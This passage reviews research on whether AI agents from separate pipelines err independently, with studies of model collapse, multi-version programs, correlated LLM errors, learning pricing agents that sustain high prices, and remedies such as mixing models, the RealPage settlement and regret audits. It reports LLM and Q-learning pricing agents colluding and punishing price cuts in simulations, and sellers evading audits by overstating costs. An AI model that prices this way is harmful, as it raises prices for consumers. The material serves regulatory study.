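Hodel and West measured how the trade-off changes over repeated retraining, using language models instead of pricing programs. They used small models from two families, OPT and GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters each. They trained either one model on a fixed set of Wikipedia text, or 2, 4 or 16 copies on equal random shares of it. Each trained model then generated continuations of the passages in its share. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled each group's output, divided it equally among the group's models for the next round of training, and continued for ten rounds. They scored each group by its models' average perplexity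 on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

A single model did best at first because it had the most real text to learn from. It had the best average over the first three rounds for OPT and the first two for GPT-2, but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models had the best average in both families. Sixteen models started badly and improved. The best number of models rose as Hodel and West averaged over more rounds, and it kept rising when they extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds.

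They then varied the conditions:

- With OPT models of 350 million parameters, the best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, the most they tested. Larger models declined faster when there were only one or two of them.
- More text had mixed effects. It raised the best number over shorter periods for the larger OPT model but lowered it for GPT-2 models of a given size.
- Replacing 10 per cent of the generated text with original text in every round helped the single model most. This narrowed the differences between groups but hardly changed which number was best over each period.
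- When each additional model brought new text instead of taking a share of the old, larger groups did better from the start.

Some of the benefit may come from training each model on less generated text, rather than from the models' different errors. In a group of 16, each model trains on a sixteenth as much of this text per round, and Hodel and West argue that once the text is worse than what a model already knows, more of it does more harm. But they report that the amount of training data cannot fully explain the results. Adding more similar models did not prevent the decline, while one OPT model paired with one GPT-2 model did better than two models from the same family.

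The experiment supports splitting a fixed amount of data when models will retrain many times. It does not test fully separate pipelines, because after the first round every model trained on text from the whole group. Groups of every size also lost some of their initial variety, as the spread of scores across models and passages narrowed over the ten rounds. In the earlier bell-curve example, models that never exchanged data stayed different, but mainly because each drifted from the truth.

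The results also concern text prediction, where a model's mistakes don't change the Wikipedia passages in the test. In a market, a seller's mistake about demand changes its own sales and its rivals' records.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Developers who never talk to one another can still make the same mistakes. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written versions of a program and follow the majority, on the assumption that different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

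Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

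Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. The blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, but would have done so only about twice if their failures had been independent.

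Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing catches unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They caution that their result comes from a single small program and does not show that multiple versions are useless.

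Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Using different languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counts the cases in which at least two programs in the same language failed, and gets 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. At least 416 of the 429 cases must therefore have made two or more programs fail in each language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification and found no ambiguity behind the students' common faults.

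Despite the shared failures, voting worked well. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three deciding by majority vote failed 131 times. More than two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Partial independence therefore helps when someone can compare the answers before acting on them. Competing sellers have no such check, because each shop charges whatever its own program recommends.

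### Language models from different companies

A firm that wants its software to differ from a rival's might choose a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes. In one set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set, covering 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

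Models from the same company agreed more, but in the first set a shared company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. Firms that each choose the best model available may therefore end up with similar errors even if they choose different suppliers.

Some of this agreement may come from hard questions and tempting wrong answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to allow for difficulty. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had also classified. An error meant disagreeing with the majority of those people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

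effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. The nine models' majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7 per cent of that shortfall, or 14 per cent with a finer measure.

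Correlations between pairs can still miss the worst case, in which every agent is wrong at once. Imagine four equally common kinds of week and three programs that each misjudge two of them:

| | Program 1 is wrong in | Program 2 is wrong in | Program 3 is wrong in | All three are wrong in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market X | weeks 1 and 2 | weeks 1 and 3 | weeks 1 and 4 | week 1 |
| Market Y | weeks 1 and 2 | weeks 1 and 3 | weeks 2 and 3 | no week |

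In both markets, any two programs are wrong together a quarter of the time, exactly as often as if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in market X and never in market Y.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in practice. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on just 17 problems. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same six of 46 science questions wrong. The paper lists shared training biases, common misconceptions and flawed questions as possible causes.

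Choosing a different family can also matter less than choosing a more accurate model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose that each model has a probability p of 20 per cent of being wrong about a false claim. Two models with independent errors would both be wrong on 4 per cent of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they are both wrong on 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while lowering p to 15 per cent and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

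Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in this example, which are averages within and across families of open-weight models. They used simple classifiers that take the models' internal activity as input. Shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent when they paired models from different families rather than the same family. With another kind of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent, although the correlation again fell.

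None of these tests involved learning from a market. They are evidence about the errors agents have before they enter one, and they weaken the assumption that agents from separate suppliers make independent judgements.

### What separate pipelines can share

Two firms may honestly describe their pipelines as separate and still have several things in common:

- Data. Firms that never exchange files may still buy the same market report or train on the same public prices, as German petrol stations could.
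- A base model. Different products can be adaptations of one model. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove for a simplified group of agents that a shared base model sets a minimum level of extreme loss, which adding more agents cannot reduce.
- A vendor. One company's update can change many clients' prices on the same night, even if each client's data stay in a separate database.
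- Benchmarks. If developers all keep the version that scores best on the same test, they will tend to remove the errors that the test detects and keep the ones it misses.
- The market itself. Each firm's prices still affect its rivals' records.

Buyers may have trouble checking even the first few. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the models were directly related.

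### Pricing programs trained apart

Separate training works better against learned collusion, at least at first. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues lost most of their extra profit when they competed against programs from another training run. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) studied this more closely in nearly the same simulated market. The researchers trained many pairs of programs, took one program from each of two pairs, and let them compete without further learning.

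During training, the programs earned between 70 and 87 per cent of the possible gain from competitive to monopoly profit. Against an unfamiliar rival with the same costs, they earned roughly the competitive profit on average, and playing for longer did not help. When the new rival had different costs, the gain fell by 72 per cent on average.

The programs had overfitted to their partners, learning responses that worked only with those rivals. Two pairs could settle at the same high price but return to it differently after a price war. For example, A's program might have learned to return to 6 after one week at 4, while B's learned to wait two weeks. When the two programs are paired, A's returns to 6 while B's is still at 4. If neither program encountered this combination of prices after settling with its original partner, both may respond with whatever was left in their tables from early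 random experiments.

These programs were hardly independent, since they used the same learning method and settings. Yet different random choices during training were enough to disrupt the high prices, even when the programs' costs were equal. Separate training is therefore a promising remedy for this kind of collusion, provided the programs stop learning when they enter the market.

Firms would probably let the programs keep updating. When Eschenbaum and colleagues allowed this, without random exploration, profits again fell at first but eventually recovered much of the gain. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) puts the delay in earlier studies at roughly 40,000 rounds. A petrol station that changes its price nine times a day would take about 12 years to reach that number, but a program that reprices every minute would take only four weeks. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*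 (2026) points out that firms would also lose real profits during this relearning, because it takes place at live prices.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also tested programs that could see only their own last price. With less information, the programs learned simpler policies that depended less on a particular rival. In some markets, mostly those with higher costs, prices were high in training and stayed just as high with a new rival. The researchers therefore worry more about firms coordinating the design of their software than about programs learning to collude by themselves. But a program that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut, so these high prices are not collusion in the sense used here.

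### Meeting in one market

Even programs that share no data or messages can become linked by competing with each other. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this by randomly varying which Q-learning programs competed with each other. In half of the runs, each program kept the same partner throughout. In the other half, four programs were reshuffled into new pairs about every 50 rounds. All the programs started with the same Q-table, so any difference between the two arrangements had to arise after the start.

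Programs that kept the same partner earned more in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 27 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, or about 1.1 a week in the two-firm market. Prices also rose when programs could not see their rival's prices. The effect then lasted until the end of training, but it faded when prices were visible.

Punishment cannot explain the result with hidden prices. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the spontaneous coupling described earlier, in which two programs' profit estimates move together. Only about half of their predictions from this explanation were right, so the mechanism is still uncertain. In a follow-up with a simpler program, having one permanent partner raised profits by 23 per cent of the gap, while having about three raised them by only 5 per cent, which was not clearly different from zero. Sellers with a single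 close rival may therefore be the hardest to keep independent.

Sellers that estimate demand can also lose their initial differences. Suppose the true slope of customers' response to price is −2. A's program starts with an estimate of −1.5, based on 50 weeks of records from one town, and B's starts with −2.5, based on 50 weeks from another. Their errors are equally large and in opposite directions, which is the kind of difference separate data should produce.

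The firms then compete for 450 weeks, and both programs refit to all their records. Suppose their prices move together as strongly as in the earlier three-week table, so that fitting the new records alone would give both firms a slope of −1.5. If prices have the same average and spread in the old and new records, A's estimate stays at −1.5 and B's moves to −1.6. The gap between the estimates has shrunk from 1 to 0.1, and both programs now make nearly the same mistake, although the firms have never shared a file.

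If both firms instead keep varying their prices at random and independently of each other, the new records suggest the true slope of −2. The estimates then move to −1.95 for A and −2.05 for B. The programs become as similar as before, but their estimates are now close to the true slope.

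## Mixing agents and limiting shared information

Separate training gives sellers different programs, but competition in one market can make the programs' errors alike again. Other remedies apply while the programs compete, by changing which agents meet in a market or what those agents can learn about one another.

### Pairs of unequal agents

High prices held up by threats last only if each firm cares enough about future profits. Suppose both firms in our market charge 6, and both return to 4 for good once either notices the other charging 4. A firm that undercuts earns 40 instead of 36 in the first week, then 32 instead of 36 in every later week. Undercutting gains the firm 4 now but loses it 4 a week afterwards, which is not worthwhile if its discount factor is at least 0.5.

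Keppo and colleagues extend this calculation to rivals who may miss a price cut. If the rival notices a cut with probability d, the required discount factor in our market is 1 / (1 + d). It is 0.67 when the rival notices half of all cuts, and no discount factor below 1 is enough when the rival notices none. Each firm has to meet its own condition, so a single firm that is impatient or does not see its rival's prices can end the arrangement.

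They then tested pairs of pricing agents, mostly running on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The prompt told each agent how much to value future profits. They ran each kind of pair ten times for up to 1,000 periods, ending a run early if the two prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods.

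| Pair of agents | Price | Excess over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both ignoring the future | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one ignoring the future | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Patient language model and a Q-learner that had stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
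| Patient language model and a Q-learner that was still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents weaken coordination. But replacing a patient agent with an impatient one also lowers the pair's average patience, and the result of 10 per cent is about halfway between 22 and 0. Two agents with the same moderate patience might have produced the same result. The test of unequal access to data has a similar problem, because it did not include a pair in which neither agent saw its rival's prices. When Bichler and colleagues hid rivals' prices from both agents, the excess roughly halved.

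In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried 1.65, got no response, and settled at 1.55, taking some of the less informed agent's customers. In a real market, a firm losing customers this way would have a reason to buy the missing data.

Agents with different model sizes still settled, but they took 458 periods instead of 195, with the smaller model gradually following the larger one.

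The pairs with a Q-learner never settled. For such runs, Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in the last period instead of the average price, which makes the excess look smaller.

### More firms, and a stronger model

Keppo and colleagues also tried three, four and five patient agents. They report excesses of 36, 11 and 3 per cent, but they compare every price with the competitive price for two firms. The competitive price falls as firms join, so the table uses values for both benchmarks recalculated from the demand formula.

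| Firms | Price charged | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Excess over competitive | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 26% |

Three agents charged the monopoly price. Prices with four or five agents were further from it than with two, so having more firms seems to help. But customers of four firms still paid about as much above the competitive price as customers of two. The figure for five firms is again the lowest price in the last period.

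The remedies looked weaker with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, in five runs of each setup. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price. Unequal patience lowered the markup to 36 per cent and unequal data to 42 per cent, which is well above what even the equally informed DeepSeek agents charged.

### Leaders and followers in mixed markets

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested models from different companies in markets of four firms. Lee used each provider's cheapest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning set as low as possible. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

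When all four firms used the same model, the profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude, 72 for Gemini, 24 for DeepSeek and −15 for GPT. GPT's figure is negative because its prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and customers stopped buying. The next table compares mixed markets with the average of the corresponding single-model markets.

| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average of single-model markets |
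|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| One of each | 2% | 40% |

Across all markets, mixing made no significant difference. The results for particular combinations are also uncertain, since none remained significant in Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons. The pattern suggests that the choice of models matters more than how many different models there are.

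Lee traces the pattern to opening prices. In every run, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which these two models rarely changed their prices. Prices in markets with Gemini started higher and usually settled higher.

In its market with DeepSeek, Gemini gained less than its rival. The Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79, and that small difference gave each DeepSeek firm extra profit worth 28 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Lee warns that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one running the model that gained least of the three that kept prices high.

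Lee calls these outcomes collusion, but they only partly fit the definition used here. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents did so 18 per cent of the time. Prices seem to stay high in large part because agents stop adjusting them, with little punishment for undercutting.

In the market with one of each model, customers kept 94 per cent of what they would gain from competitive instead of monopoly prices, but only five of the 20 runs settled. A rule requiring rivals to use different models would have lowered prices in some of these markets and raised them in others. Regulators would have had to test the markets to find out which. Lee expects the ranking to change as providers replace their models.

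### Adding a seller, a fine or a warning

One seller using a simple competitive strategy may be enough to disrupt collusion among the others. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models N sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the AI agents may use any threats that make a high price stable. One seller whose profit is at or below the median then goes back to pricing by hand, which the paper models as a no-regret rule.

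In the long run, the average market price with N sellers is then at most (1 + ln N) / N. This limit is 0.85 with two sellers and 0.33 with ten, so one such seller helps little in a small market. It holds only if the agents choose their strategies in advance. If they can adapt to the seller that has switched, the price can stay high with any number of sellers. If five sellers switch, the limit is 0.09 whatever the others do.

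Garra compared three measures in simulated markets with two language-model sellers. Adding a third seller that chose its prices at random worked best and pushed prices below the competitive level. Someone would have to pay for such a seller and supply its goods. Expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level, but an authority would need to detect the overcharge and calculate its size.

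A warning in the prompt was the easiest measure to apply but the least effective, since some of the excess remained. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, however, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini agents to 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. Sellers would make almost no profit at that price, so they have little reason to add the instruction, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that anyone could check whether they had.

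### When agents update and what they see

Most simulations have both sellers change their prices at the same time. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learners update their prices at random times and varied how often the updates coincided.

Programs that could not see their rival's prices charged roughly the competitive price when the two never updated at the same time, and higher prices when they often did. The spontaneous coupling described earlier requires both programs to return to the high price together, because a program that returns alone earns less and soon lowers its price again. Coupling is therefore less likely among shops that reprice at different times than in auctions, where everyone bids at once.

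The result changed when programs could see their rival's prices. Programs that saw the rival's current price kept prices high and punished cuts even if their updates never coincided. Programs that saw only the rival's average price since their own last update did so mainly when updates often coincided. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms give sellers averages instead of live prices. They used only ten runs per setting in this part of the study.

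Timing rules and price displays also affect shoppers. Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme requires petrol stations to set their prices once a day, all at the same time, so that drivers can compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues cite several studies that link the scheme to higher prices. They also cite evidence that Germany strengthened competition by publishing petrol prices without fixing when stations may change them. Hiding prices from sellers but not from shoppers is difficult, because a program can read the same web page as a customer. Conjeaud and colleagues propose regulating this automated collection.

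Hiding rivals' prices also creates a problem for sellers that estimate demand. The two firms stuck at 4.8 got there because neither recorded the other's price. Sharing average prices would help, because A's weekly sales in our market depend on B's average price that week, and A needs only that number to correct its estimate. The average also gives A a slower and less precise signal for punishing a price cut. Having the firms update at different times would not correct the estimate on its own, because their prices can still drift in the same direction over many weeks.

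Deliberate noise can also help these sellers, because independent random price changes reveal the true slope of demand and cost them little. Noise works differently among trading agents.

### Making investors' agents sell less in step

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* simulates financial advisers' agents that manage 5 per cent of the stock market. Many of them follow automatic risk rules. One kind sells when prices become more volatile, and another halves a client's holdings after a 15 per cent loss. The paper measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods.

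| Change | Effect on the worst falls | Effect on clients, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Limit on the agents' daily trading in busy periods | −35% | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
| All three together | −63% | +0.36 ± 0.34 |
| Ten equally popular model providers | 0% | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's forecasts | +12% | −2.26 ± 0.26 |

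The measure of the effect on clients accounts for risk as well as returns. Noise hurt clients because agents kept trading on it, replacing their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once. Using models from different providers did not help because the models' opinions mostly moved money between shares, while the risk rules made many clients sell everything at the same time.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent followed a volatility rule, varied settings reduced the worst falls by 65 per cent, while slower trading reduced them by 19 per cent. The agents were reacting to swings in the whole market, which slower trading could not remove. When every agent followed a loss rule, slower trading reduced the falls by 34 per cent, and varied settings had no clear effect.

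Spreading clients across several providers does protect the market against one provider's mistake. In the simulation, false bad news reached only one provider's clients. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when that provider served 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal providers.

The low cost to clients is less certain than the reduction in the worst falls. Under 14 other sets of assumptions, the three measures together reduced those falls by 59 to 70 per cent, but their estimated effect on clients ranged from a loss of 1.03 points to a gain of 2.73. A strict trading limit can also be intrusive, as the tightest version was in force on 54 per cent of days. All of these figures come from simulated agents that follow fixed rules.

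### The RealPage settlement

The US government's settlement with RealPage limits the data a real vendor can use. Its two main terms, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), require RealPage to stop using competitors' nonpublic, sensitive data when its software recommends a rent, and to stop training its models on active leases.

The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed final judgment defines an active lease as one in effect on a given date, based on its recorded end date. A one-year lease signed in January 2026 therefore cannot enter the training data before January 2027. According to the department's November 2025 announcement, nonpublic training data must also be at least 12 months old.

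Under its antitrust settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, RealPage pays no financial penalty but may not use geographic models narrower than a state, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). The company also may not survey landlords for nonpublic data to use in its pricing products or host their discussions of pricing strategies, according to the department's impact statement.

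The settlement is now in force. WSOC-TV reported that a judge in North Carolina had approved it. On 18 May 2026, MLex described the approval as final in its headline but preliminary in the summary below. A later U.S. Department of Justice document refers to the judgment as entered. A federal court also approved a settlement of nearly $360 million in a private case brought by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

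The settlement removes current private data from the pool, but landlords still have a common vendor and can see one another's advertised rents. The later Justice Department document counts as public any asking rent or discount that a landlord would give to a genuine prospective renter. It adds that charging for information does not by itself make it nonpublic. In its commentary *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft tells landlords that they can carry on mostly as before.

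Even a year-old table of both firms' prices and sales would let a vendor recover our whole demand formula if demand had not changed. The vendor's program could then recommend either the competitive or the monopoly price without any current data from the rival, so the program's goal matters at least as much as the age of its data. The department's announcement partly addresses that goal by requiring RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents.

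The rule on geography could cause every client in the same town to start with the same error. If customers are much more sensitive to price in one town than in another, a statewide estimate is wrong in both. Landlords' own records may correct the error over time.

Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the RealPage case. But they hid a rival's ordinary prices from one of two firms, whereas the settlement keeps nonpublic data from all of RealPage's clients and leaves advertised rents visible. Keppo and colleagues also note that rental records show both what competitors charge and what tenants will pay, and they cite work by Bimpikis and co-authors showing that limiting firms' data about customers can leave those customers worse off.

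### Shared software in other rules

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip did not restrain competition for hotel rooms merely by licensing the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

California and New York both passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers software that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. Firms may not use or distribute it as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and they may not pressure others into adopting its recommendations. New York's law, which applies to rented homes, covers software that collects rents, supply figures or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them, and recommends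 rents or other terms.

| Rule | Common data | Common vendor | Sight of rivals' public prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | No current nonpublic data; older data can train models | No ban | No ban |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* | No ruling on pooled confidential data | Lawful by itself | No ruling |
| California | Limits on shared software that uses competitors' data, in cases of agreement or pressure | No general ban | No ban for a firm's own program |
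| New York, rented homes | Ban on pooling landlords' data to recommend rents | No ban without pooling | No ban for a landlord's own program |

None of these rules affects the two firms at 4.8, because they share no data or vendor and neither sees the other's prices. General US antitrust law does not cover them either, because it normally requires evidence of an agreement, as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains.

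### Auditing a seller's own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that could apply to such firms. An auditor uses one seller's records to find the weeks in which it charged a particular price. If a different price would have earned clearly more in those same weeks, the seller has high calibrated regret and fails the test.

Firm A would have earned 35.28 a week at a price of 4.2 instead of 34.56 at 4.8, so its regret is 0.72. If two firms both charge 6, each has a regret of 4.5, because the best reply is a price of 4.5, which earns 40.5 instead of 36. The audit doesn't have to establish whether threats or a mistaken estimate of demand caused the high price. It also tests each seller separately, so a competitive seller can pass whatever its rivals do.

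The auditor has to check each price separately, because an overall comparison can miss a problem. Suppose B alternates between 6 and 2, and A knows this and charges 5 and 3.5 in turn. A earns 32.25 on average, more than the 32 it could earn from the best single price. But in the weeks when A charged 5, a price of 4.5 would have earned 0.5 more. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a rival can lead some common learning programs to charge prices above the competitive level for long periods while both firms pass the overall comparison.

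The audit requires sellers to try different prices, because sales at 4.8 do not show what would have happened at 4.2. In the first version, a seller had to give every available price some probability of being chosen and record those probabilities. The refined version lets a seller leave some prices out, but assumes the worst about those prices that is consistent with the seller's records. A firm that had only ever charged 4.8 would find it hard to pass. If both firms experimented independently to pass, the data would also correct their estimates of demand.

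A seller can still pass the audit by appearing to have higher costs. In our market, a price of 4.8 is the best reply to 4.8 for a firm with a unit cost of 1.2, and a price of 6 is the best reply to 6 for a firm with a unit cost of 3. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learners with high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor accepted a range of costs extending far above the true one. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each industry.

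That works better against large overcharges than small ones. If the auditor accepts any unit cost up to 1, two firms that charge 6 still fail, because even at a cost of 1, each would earn 2 more a week by charging 5. The firms at 4.8 would almost certainly pass, because at a cost of 1, their best alternative price is 4.7, which would earn only 0.02 more a week.
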